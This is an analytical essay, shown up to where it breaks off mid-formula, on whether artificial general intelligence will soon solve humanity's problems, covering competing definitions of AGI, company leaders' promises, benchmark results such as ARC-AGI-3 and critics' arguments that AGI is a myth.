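# Whether artificial general intelligence will soon solve humanity's problems

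## The promise of AGI and the argument behind it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The heads of several large technology companies say that AGI will come soon and that it will then solve major human problems such as disease, poverty and climate change. Critics call this promise a myth, though they disagree about which part is false. Investors and governments already spend money and write policy on the expectation that the promise is at least roughly true.

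### Language models, agents and AGI

Most of the current excitement is about large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A developer trains such a model on a huge amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, then trains it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, describe what chatbots do as "predicting words from other words". This description fits the first stage of training well, but tests are needed to find out how hard a problem such a program can solve.

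An agent is an AI system that uses software and tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. Most agents today are built around a language model. If a user wants to fly to Lisbon, an agent opens the airlines' sites, compares the fares and fills in the booking form, whereas a chatbot only writes advice.

AGI is a level of ability that AI systems might reach, and people define it differently. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, defines it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*). Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic prefers the phrase "powerful AI", which he describes in *Machines of Loving Grace*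 as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.

Superintelligence goes beyond AGI in capability and means AI far better than the best people in nearly every intellectual field. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world rather than by what it can do. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy used the term for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, as Muehlhauser explains in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. By this definition, a collection of specialised programs could be transformative if it remade the economy, even if none of them were an AGI, and an AGI that never left its laboratory would not be transformative.

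### The promise from 1959 to 2026

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War, stated the core of the promise in a 1959 lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Good said that once a machine could design a better machine, an "explosion" would follow, people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, and nobody would need to work. He said that whether this led to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on the machines, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

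The better-known version came six years later. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) claimed that "the survival of man" depends on building such a machine early. He argued that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one again, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine "is the last invention that man need ever make".

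People often leave out the second half of Good's sentence, though the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge includes it. There Good adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. No one has built it yet, so he was wrong about the timing, but this is little evidence about the mechanism he described, which would start only once the machine existed.

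DeepMind made the promise of AGI its business plan. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis recalled pitching the company to British venture capitalists in 2010 as "step one, solve intelligence, step two, use it to solve everything else". The investors were confused, Hassabis said, "but we really meant it". Step one meant building AGI, and step two meant using it to answer the big questions in science and medicine. Hassabis has since widened step two to include productivity and much else. As he recalled it, the plan had no deadline and promised faster progress first to scientists and, through them, to everyone else.

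OpenAI's 2018 charter is more cautious than the speeches that came after it. It gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and says that the timeline "remains uncertain". The charter sets out how OpenAI will behave if AGI comes, but doesn't predict that AGI will solve any particular problem. It even commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, for instance one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

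In September 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024) that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Morris (2024), in the Fortune article *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, calculated that 2,000 days is five and a half years and 5,000 is just under fourteen. Counting from the essay's date, that gives a range from early 2030 to the middle of 2038.

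Altman's evidence was that deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data, works, and that it improves predictably as developers add computing power and data. He said AI could bring a tutor for every child, better healthcare, a repaired climate, a space colony and the discovery of all of physics, and that "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now". But he warned that without enough chips and energy, wars would be fought over AI and it would be "mostly a tool for rich people". This worry about scarcity is reasonable, and it is also an argument for building the data centres that OpenAI needed.

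Four months later, Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, repeated the promise at the White House. On 21 January 2025 he joined President Trump to announce Stargate, a partnership of SoftBank, Oracle and OpenAI to build AI data centres in the United States. The partners would begin with $100 billion and aim for $500 billion over four years, Fortune (2025) reported. Son said AGI was coming "very, very soon" but was not the goal, because superintelligence would follow and solve issues that people had never imagined they could solve. In the same speech he spoke of "solving many, many issues with the power of AI" (WBUR, 2025). He did not name the issues or give a year for superintelligence. Altman was a little more specific at the same event, predicting that diseases would "get cured at an unprecedented rate" (Just Security).

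OpenAI restated its position in April 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that "universal prosperity" was possible but that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", since a handful of companies might end up controlling superintelligence. He added that governments may need to consider new economic models if everyone is to share in the gains. *Our principles* uses the term AGI twice, down from twelve times in the charter by Index.vn's count.

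The most detailed recent version of this promise comes from Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), he called the rest of the decade the likely "decisive period" for the technology. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), he wrote that people will be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years", and that each of them will have a personal agent and a tutor with a doctorate in every subject. Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had set out to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and he now expects that to be possible "much sooner". Under his plan, billions of people will have free access, and anyone who wants more computing power will pay a price set by auction.

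In an earlier op-ed, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), Zuckerberg takes the arrival of superintelligence as settled. He writes that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist" but who will have access to it.

People outside the companies that build the models have also made this promise, in looser terms. Hanna and Bender cite former Google head Eric Schmidt's view that nobody should worry about the emissions of AI systems because AGI will solve climate change, and California governor Gavin Newsom's suggestion that AI can solve traffic and homelessness. Newsom spoke of AI, which already exists, rather than AGI, but a listener could easily take the two claims to be the same.

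### Four premises and a conclusion

Statements like these are hard to test whole. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI's promoters place their promises in so indefinite a future that nobody can check them in the present, and that this keeps attention and investment alive for longer than ordinary hype would. The charge fits Son's speech. It fits Good less well, whose date came and went, and Zuckerberg's "next few years" will run out too. But even a vague promise has parts, and researchers can examine some of those now. Written out as an argument, the promise has four premises:

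1. AGI is a definite thing, so that informed people could agree whether a given system is one.
2. AGI will exist in the near term.
3. Intelligence is what the unsolved problems lack. They persist mainly because nobody has been clever enough to work out the solution.
4. The solutions will reach the people who have the problems.

The conclusion is that AGI will soon solve humanity's major problems.

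"Near term" means within about five years, by the end of 2031. Son's "very, very soon" and Zuckerberg's "next few years" fall inside that window on any ordinary reading. Altman's "few thousand days" fits only at its short end, because 2,000 days from his essay run out in March 2030 but 3,000 run out in December 2032. The deadline applies to AGI itself. The solutions would come later, and how much later depends on the third and fourth premises.

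"Solve" also needs a careful definition, because a problem can count as solved when there is an answer, a product or an outcome. If a girl cannot read the blackboard, the answer is an optician's measurement of which lenses would correct her eyesight. The product is a pair of glasses with those lenses, on sale in a shop. The outcome is that she wears them in class and can read. Each stage can fail after the one before it has succeeded. More knowledge of optics would not help if her parents don't have the money, the shop is a day's journey away, or she leaves the glasses in her bag because other children laugh at them.

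The stages matter because AI's best-known scientific success is at the first one. DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of the two hundred million proteins known to science, a problem that had stood in biology for fifty years. Hassabis, in the conversation with Manyika, says that this "opens up opportunities in drug discovery and disease understanding", but an opportunity to find a drug is two stages away from a patient getting well. The leaders' statements mix these stages. "The discovery of all of physics" would be an answer, a cure for a disease is a product, and Altman's "fixing the climate" is an outcome, which would require billions of people and most governments to act on whatever the machine had worked out.

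The conclusion needs all four premises. If AGI is not a definite thing, a company can announce it by choosing a convenient definition, and the announcement would imply nothing about cancer or poverty. If AGI is definite but fifty years off, it may one day do everything that Good hoped, but not soon. AGI could also arrive in 2029 and leave the problems unsolved because they persist for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. In *AI Won't Solve Humanity's Problems*, a reply to Zuckerberg, the essayist Caitlin Johnstone (2026) argues that humanity has for generations had the means to end extreme poverty, and that people with money and power stop it from happening. She asserts this more than she demonstrates it, and her argument is stronger for poverty than for Alzheimer's disease, which has no cure for anyone to withhold. Still, if she is right about even some of the problems, a more intelligent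 machine would not solve those.

The fourth premise can fail even when the first three hold. A machine might find a treatment that only rich countries can buy. Good's proviso also applies here, since a machine that people cannot control may find a solution and never supply it. Company leaders themselves treat this premise as open, as Altman does when he writes that the outcome is not guaranteed. Zuckerberg proposes free access to the tool, but this solves only part of the problem, because a drug designed by a free agent still has to reach the village pharmacy. He partly acknowledges this when he asks regulators to streamline how they test and approve new treatments.

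An argument that needs all of its premises to be true is less likely to hold than any one of them. Suppose someone thinks it 80 per cent likely that AGI is a definite thing. If it is, they think it 60 per cent likely to arrive by the end of 2031. If it does arrive by then, they think it 50 per cent likely that a lack of intelligence is what keeps humanity's problems unsolved, and if that is also true, 50 per cent likely that the solutions will reach people. The chance that all four premises hold is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.12, or 12 per cent, even though this person gave each one at least 50 per cent.

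The numbers are invented and only illustrate how the parts combine. If each premise has a probability of 90 per cent, the product is 66 per cent, and an even chance overall requires about 84 per cent for each. A known hazard of this method is that anyone can make a claim look improbable by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a middling probability. Judging each premise "given the ones before it" guards against this. If AGI has arrived and intelligence was what was missing, machines might also help to run factories and clinics, so the last probability could deserve to be higher than a first guess.

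The 12 per cent estimate also depends on treating "the problems" as one block that AGI either solves or does not. Partial success, in which some problems are solved for some people, is more likely. On the same invented figures, the last two premises give a problem a 25 per cent chance of being solved once AGI exists (0.5 × 0.5). If there were five separate problems with independent outcomes, AGI would have a 76 per cent chance of solving at least one, and the overall chance would rise from 12 to about 37 per cent. Real problems share obstacles such as money and politics, so the true gain would be smaller. Some partial success does not require the first two premises, because systems that are not AGI, such as AlphaFold, can contribute to it. Someone can therefore reject the promise and still be very hopeful about AI, for example by expecting it to defeat several cancers in rich countries by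 2040 but leave world poverty roughly where it is.

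## What would count as AGI

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a hard case for the first premise, that AGI is a definite thing. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this model" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI did not officially call the model AGI (Android Authority, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*).

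Others took sides within days. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, however, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Their remarks appear in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

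Brockman and Walsh may not disagree much about what Astra can do. Brockman was impressed by how fast it works through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, whereas Walsh was asking whether it matches every human cognitive ability. A model could easily pass the one standard and fail the other. The definitions in use fall into roughly five kinds:

| Kind of definition | What would satisfy it | Where AI systems stood in late 2026 |
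|---|---|---|
| Economic | A system that works on its own and beats people at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| Cognitive | A system with every cognitive ability of the human mind | Probably not met |
| Graded | A chosen mark on a scale, such as the median skilled adult on most tasks | Below the mark in ratings from 2024 and 2025 |
| Learning efficiency | A system that learns any skill a person can, from as little experience | Met on one set of puzzle games |
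| Originality | A system that works out general relativity from what people knew in 1911 | Ordinary models cannot take the test, because they have read Einstein |

Older definitions required more than most of these. At first the term covered any task a person could do, including making a cup of coffee or fixing a car, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. When robotics fell behind the rest of computing, most of the field narrowed the definition to tasks done on a computer, and some companies later narrowed it again to economically valuable ones.

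### Economic and cognitive definitions

No single benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI systems) can settle whether a system meets the definition in OpenAI's charter. That would require a list of the work people do, weighted by its value, and a comparison between the system and the people who do that work. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a benchmark of professional work, and 40.9 per cent on a set of internal data science tasks. The post gives no human scores alongside these figures, so they don't show whether Astra outperforms people at this work.

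In outside tests by Artificial Analysis, Astra did better than OpenAI's previous model on long knowledge-work tasks but worse, by about the same margin, on a benchmark weighted by economic value, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Work also includes nursing, building and driving, which none of these tests cover.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the charter's definition itself. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, and that the definition favours productivity over care and ethical judgement. Her objection is a good reason not to treat it as a definition of intelligence, but a weaker reason to drop it as a measure of economic effect, which an investor or a finance ministry may want. The measure is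 flawed even for them, because a task usually loses its market value once machines can do it cheaply. People were once paid to do arithmetic, but nobody now includes it when asking how much valuable work machines have yet to take over.

Hassabis's definition, a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, is harder to meet. A system fails it by lacking a single ability, which is why Walsh's eight-year-old matters. In October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, so current systems do not yet meet his own definition. Showing that a system fails this definition would also be much easier than showing that it passes. Existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people, according to *Measuring Progress Toward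 AGI* (2026), which proposes a list of abilities that such tests would need to cover.

### Levels and scores

Graded definitions treat AGI as a scale rather than a yes-or-no question. The best known is *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who rate systems by how well they perform and whether they are narrow or general. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo counts as a narrow Virtuoso. The general systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI", the level below Competent.

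Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the Competent level matches what most people had meant by AGI. Whether a model from late 2026 reaches it depends heavily on which tasks go on the list and which adults count as skilled. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that Morris and her colleagues grade performance finely but treat generality as all or nothing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

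*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the range and depth of a well-educated adult's mental skills. Its scoring is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of human ability tests and which divides intelligence into broad abilities. The paper uses ten of these, such as mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning and visual processing, and gives each one 10 points, so a score of 100 per cent means AGI. To score a model, the researchers adapted tasks from human tests and checked by hand which ones it could do.

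GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 9 out of 10 for general knowledge. It got only 4 for visual processing and 0 for storing new long-term memories. The memory tasks are easy for most people, such as recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation or the name of someone they met yesterday.

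Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten scores, which amounts to taking an ordinary average, so a strength in one ability can make up for a complete lack of another. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system scoring 90 per cent on speed and zero on memory storage would still get 9 points for speed, and he doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) offers an alternative to the ordinary average for this reason.

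The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. By that method GPT-5 would score 0 per cent instead of 57, but raising its memory storage score from 0 to 1 out of 10 would bring the result to about 49 per cent. Neither method is the correct one. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weightings would be reasonable and that a system with 90 per cent overall but no memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

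These figures are also old by the standards of the field. In August 2026, ten months after the paper came out, the definition's website still listed GPT-5's score of 57 per cent. OpenAI has since given Astra a way to keep notes from one stretch of work to the next and to search its earlier sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because they use a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. But people keep diaries and shopping lists too, and it isn't obvious how much of a memory has to be inside the model for it to count.

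### Learning efficiency and Astra's two scores

François Chollet, a former Google engineer, thinks tests should measure how efficiently a system learns, rather than how skilled it is. In a 2019 paper he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it needed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that a developer can make a system skilled by giving it enough training data. A system trained on a million chess games, for example, may play chess well without being quick to learn anything. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, therefore rejects the economic definition of AGI and defines it as a system that could learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

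ARC-AGI-3, the third version of ARC Prize's benchmark, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and how the game behaves, and plan a route to the end. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed. In the spring of 2026, the best models scored close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

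ARC Prize tested Astra in two ways. The model scored 99.9 per cent in one, the number OpenAI featured in its launch post, and 62.7 per cent in the other. The model was the same, and the difference came from the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can use and what information it retains. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and a model carries only its own notes from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long sessions so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

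The harness had a larger effect than the amount of thinking. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with OpenAI's features even when its reasoning setting was "none". The best run with those features cost about $19,000, against $26,000 for the best run in the Standard harness. Other models show the same effect. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent when the company changed two settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2 per cent to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

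The Provider Adapter score is arguably the fairer comparison with people, because a person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness treats all companies alike and that a future AGI should be able to cope with it. Chollet accepts companies' own settings as long as they report the settings and the cost clearly. OpenAI mentioned the changed settings in a footnote and wrote that the settings do not specifically target the benchmark.

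On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8, which The Next Web calls an enormous jump. Many news reports mistakenly compared Sol's 7.8 with Astra's 99.9, which came from a different harness. By 20 November, the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97 per cent in ARC Prize's *Results*.

Astra also learned quickly. In the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Chollet's definition is about this kind of efficiency. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines on it, but Astra has passed the human benchmark, at least on these games.

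Even so, ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", for two reasons. It had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and the games are small, closed worlds with fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world. Both reasons are fair, but according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, the foundation had also presented ARC-AGI-3 in April as a test that would warn when true AGI arrived. The top score came five months later, and people disagreed about what it meant.

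Walsh thinks that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to something new, and that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test. Scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, support him. Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9, and the gap should have been much larger if general intelligence had improved by anything like the margin in the puzzle games.

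Johnson argues more broadly that AGI has no stable definition. OpenAI has also described it as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asks which humans, smarter at what, under what conditions and with what tools. She concludes from this that Astra has not achieved AGI. Her premise is sound, but without a stable definition nobody can judge whether Astra has achieved AGI.

### The Einstein test

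Hassabis has proposed a test of originality. Developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The result would be easy to recognise, since physicists already know the theory.

Researchers cannot run this test on Astra or its rivals, because their training text contains so much about Einstein's work. Someone would have to train a new model only on books and journals from before 1911, and including even one later textbook would spoil the result. Much less text exists from that period than developers use today, so the model might fail only because it had too little training data.

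New discoveries are an indirect substitute. OpenAI reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, where the previous best bound was 240. This is original work, since nobody had published the proof before. But mathematicians had already posed the problem, whereas Einstein had to see that gravity and the shape of space were the same problem. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who made AGI a field of study, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Astra speeds up his work but lacks a creative spark.

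Passing the Einstein test would be impressive evidence of AGI, but failing it would be only weak evidence against it, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed it despite being generally intelligent. The test is a better guide to whether AI could produce the new scientific ideas that the promise of AGI depends on.

### The case that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived with the large language models of that time. They distinguish how general a system is from how good it is, which people often confuse. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate, but people could ask them to do almost anything, including tasks that nobody had trained them for.

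Agüera y Arcas attributes this to how the models are trained. To predict the next word of any text, a model has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world, so learning language makes its other abilities possible. The analogy with people is imperfect, because language and reasoning are separate in humans. Some people who lose their language after brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replied to Musser that language models have no such clean division.

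Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks also argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AGI is already here. One argument for this view is that people do not hold each other to the standards they set for machines. A woman who speaks one language, can't read music and has forgotten her algebra is still generally intelligent. If general intelligence required matching the best of humanity at everything, no human would qualify.

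Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would learn more from less, as people do, and would not need to read the whole internet first. This is Chollet's point about efficiency, and Astra's success at the puzzle games is only a partial answer to it. Astra needed few moves to learn each game, but it had already been trained on more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

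Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test a strong version of the claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several families of definition. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. The levels of Morris and her colleagues, the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet's learning efficiency did not, and the economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He did all the scoring himself, and the result for learning efficiency now needs to be rechecked. But his main finding also applies to Astra, which counts as AGI under some definitions and not others.

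The claim that AGI is already here also supports the promise that it will soon solve humanity's problems less than it seems to. If AGI arrived in 2023, its arrival did not cure cancer or end poverty. Someone who accepts the claim needs little further argument for the first two premises, but must still explain why anything should follow from them.

### The case against AGI as a research goal

Some researchers would rather drop the word as a goal than define it better. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

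- Illusion of Consensus: people use the same word and assume that they want the same thing.
- Supercharging Bad Science: researchers cannot design a test that might refute a claim about AGI if the claim is too vague, so almost any result seems to support it.
- Presuming Value-Neutrality: people present a choice about which abilities matter as a purely technical one.
- Goal Lottery: money, fashion or luck decides what researchers aim at, and the merit of the goal does not. The authors give the economic definition and the chase for top benchmark scores as examples.
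- Generality Debt: developers rely on a tool's being "general" to put off deciding what it is for, and the work they postpone gets harder.
- Normalized Exclusion: the field gets used to leaving out communities and disciplines that ought to help choose its goals.

They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue several at once and let more kinds of people help choose them. Astra's launch illustrates some of the traps well. Brockman, Huang and Walsh used the same term to mean different things, and the headline number came from a benchmark whose makers would not draw the conclusion that OpenAI's president drew.

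Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that contested ideas such as privacy and fairness can be useful, so disagreement about AGI cannot be their whole objection to AGI as a research goal. If the field needs one shared goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI and would be no easier to measure. Their argument is about how researchers should choose their aims. It does not show that machines will stay weak or have small effects, since people pursuing a badly defined goal can still build something powerful.

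### Testing the promise without the word

In September 2026, informed people disagreed about whether the same model was AGI, so the first premise is false as it stands. More evidence may not settle the disagreement. Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, which both describe a thing and praise it, so people keep disputing them even after agreeing on the facts. The dispute also has practical stakes because companies write the term into contracts, as OpenAI and Microsoft did, and whoever sets the definition decides when AGI has arrived.

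The term "AGI" is vague, but it still has clear cases. A calculator is certainly not AGI, and a system that met all five kinds of definition would be AGI by almost anyone's standard. The systems of late 2026 are in between, so whether they count as AGI depends on the definition used.

The more serious danger is that the meaning of "AGI" changes partway through the argument. On an easy definition, AGI will certainly exist by 2031, because it exists now. But the hope that AGI will cure diseases depends on a demanding definition, something like Hassabis's. An argument that uses the easy sense to show that AGI is near and the demanding sense to show what it will do proves nothing, even if every sentence is true in one of the senses.

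A forecast of AGI becomes testable once it gives a date and answers Johnson's questions about which people, tasks and tools it covers. After Huang's announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, complained that it came with "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus has made a bet that names ten requirements for AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of these look more like requirements for superintelligence. That may be true, but anyone who thinks they are too hard can propose others.

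Companies can train their models for named tasks on material very close to the test. Evaluators can rephrase the questions or write new ones, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise, but it is safer to name outcomes, which are harder to fake. The outcomes have to be more specific than "AGI will transform medicine", which nobody could check. Two that could be checked are "by the end of 2031 an AI system will have designed a drug that slows Alzheimer's disease in a large trial" and "deaths from tuberculosis will fall by half between 2026 and 2036". People could find out whether either comes true without deciding whether Astra is an AGI.

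## What critics mean by calling AGI a myth

People who call AGI a myth can mean at least five things. Some mean that nobody can build it, some that the term has no definite meaning, and some that it is decades away. Others accept that AGI may come but deny that it would solve humanity's problems. Still others mean that the story persists because it is useful to the people who tell it. These claims concern different parts of the promise and need different evidence.

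| Version of the myth claim | Premise it denies | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is impossible | AGI will exist in the near term | One working AGI |
| The word names nothing definite | AGI is a definite thing | A definition that companies and critics both accept, and that leads them to the same verdict on the same system |
| AGI is remote | AGI will exist in the near term | An AGI by the end of 2031, on a definition fixed in advance |
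| AGI would not solve the problems | Intelligence is what the problems lack, or the solutions will reach people | A large fall in extreme poverty, say, that people can trace to something an AGI worked out |
| The story persists because it serves interests | None of them | Evidence that informed people who gain nothing from AGI believe in it just as often, and change their minds with test results rather than with money |

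An AGI built in 2029 would refute the claims that AGI is impossible and that it is remote. But it might still do nothing for the poor, and the companies might still have promoted it for the money. Similarly, proof that every company leader was sincere would not make AGI arrive any sooner.

Two of the versions are also hard to reconcile. A critic who thinks "AGI" has no definite meaning cannot also prove that AGI is impossible, because a proof has to be about something definite. Researchers who offer such proofs choose a definition, so their results hold only for that definition.

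Critics often mix the versions. The title of Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* is about timing, but one of the article's main objections is that the concept is ill-defined. It also cites a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77 per cent of experts would prioritise designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. This is a view about what researchers should work on, and someone could hold it while expecting AGI next year.

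### Mueller's three fallacies

Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, traces belief in AGI to three connected fallacies. He makes the argument in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, and first made it in a white paper that the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024) summarises. His target in the white paper is the fear that AGI will wipe out humanity. The reasoning behind that fear, as he sees it, has three steps:

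1. A machine can have general intelligence, with no limit on what it can be applied to.
2. Such a machine will have goals and desires like a person's, including a wish to survive.
3. Its superior power of calculation will let it get its way against everyone else.

Mueller rejects all three. The promise that AGI will cure diseases and end poverty depends on some of them more than others, so his objections have to be weighed again when applied to that promise.

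Critics can fairly call limitless generality a myth, because neither machines nor people have it. But the usual definitions of AGI require much less. Hassabis defines AGI by the abilities of a human mind, and the "Competent" level proposed by Morris and her colleagues requires only median performance on most tasks. In 2026 a single model, GPT-6 Astra, worked through spreadsheets and web forms, learned puzzle games that came without instructions, and helped prove a theorem about prime numbers. Its abilities have gaps, but they are broad enough to show that a machine can be fairly general without being limitless.

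Anthropomorphism, the habit of giving machines human motives, matters mainly to the argument about extinction. A machine can help cure a disease without wanting anything, just as AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins without caring about them. If Mueller is right that machines will have no desires, the promise becomes a little safer, because Good worried about whether the machine would be docile. But a system can pursue a goal without desiring it. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra had to work out the goal and then reach it, and it did so on nearly every level.

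Both the promise and the fear of AGI depend on the idea that superior calculation brings unlimited power. If a machine cannot take control of the world by thinking alone, it probably cannot end poverty that way either. Ending poverty may even require more power than causing a catastrophe, since it takes the cooperation of millions of people over many years, whereas a catastrophe might start in one laboratory. Mueller's point therefore supports the view that AGI would not solve humanity's problems, but it does not show that AGI is impossible.

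### The intractability proof

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical proof for its claim that building a human-like AI by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could finish it. For example, if the number of steps doubles with each extra symbol in the input, an input of 100 symbols takes about 10³⁰ steps. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years.

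The proof begins with an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. Ingenia can collect examples of human behaviour, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, below some maximum length, that satisfies this condition:

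Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

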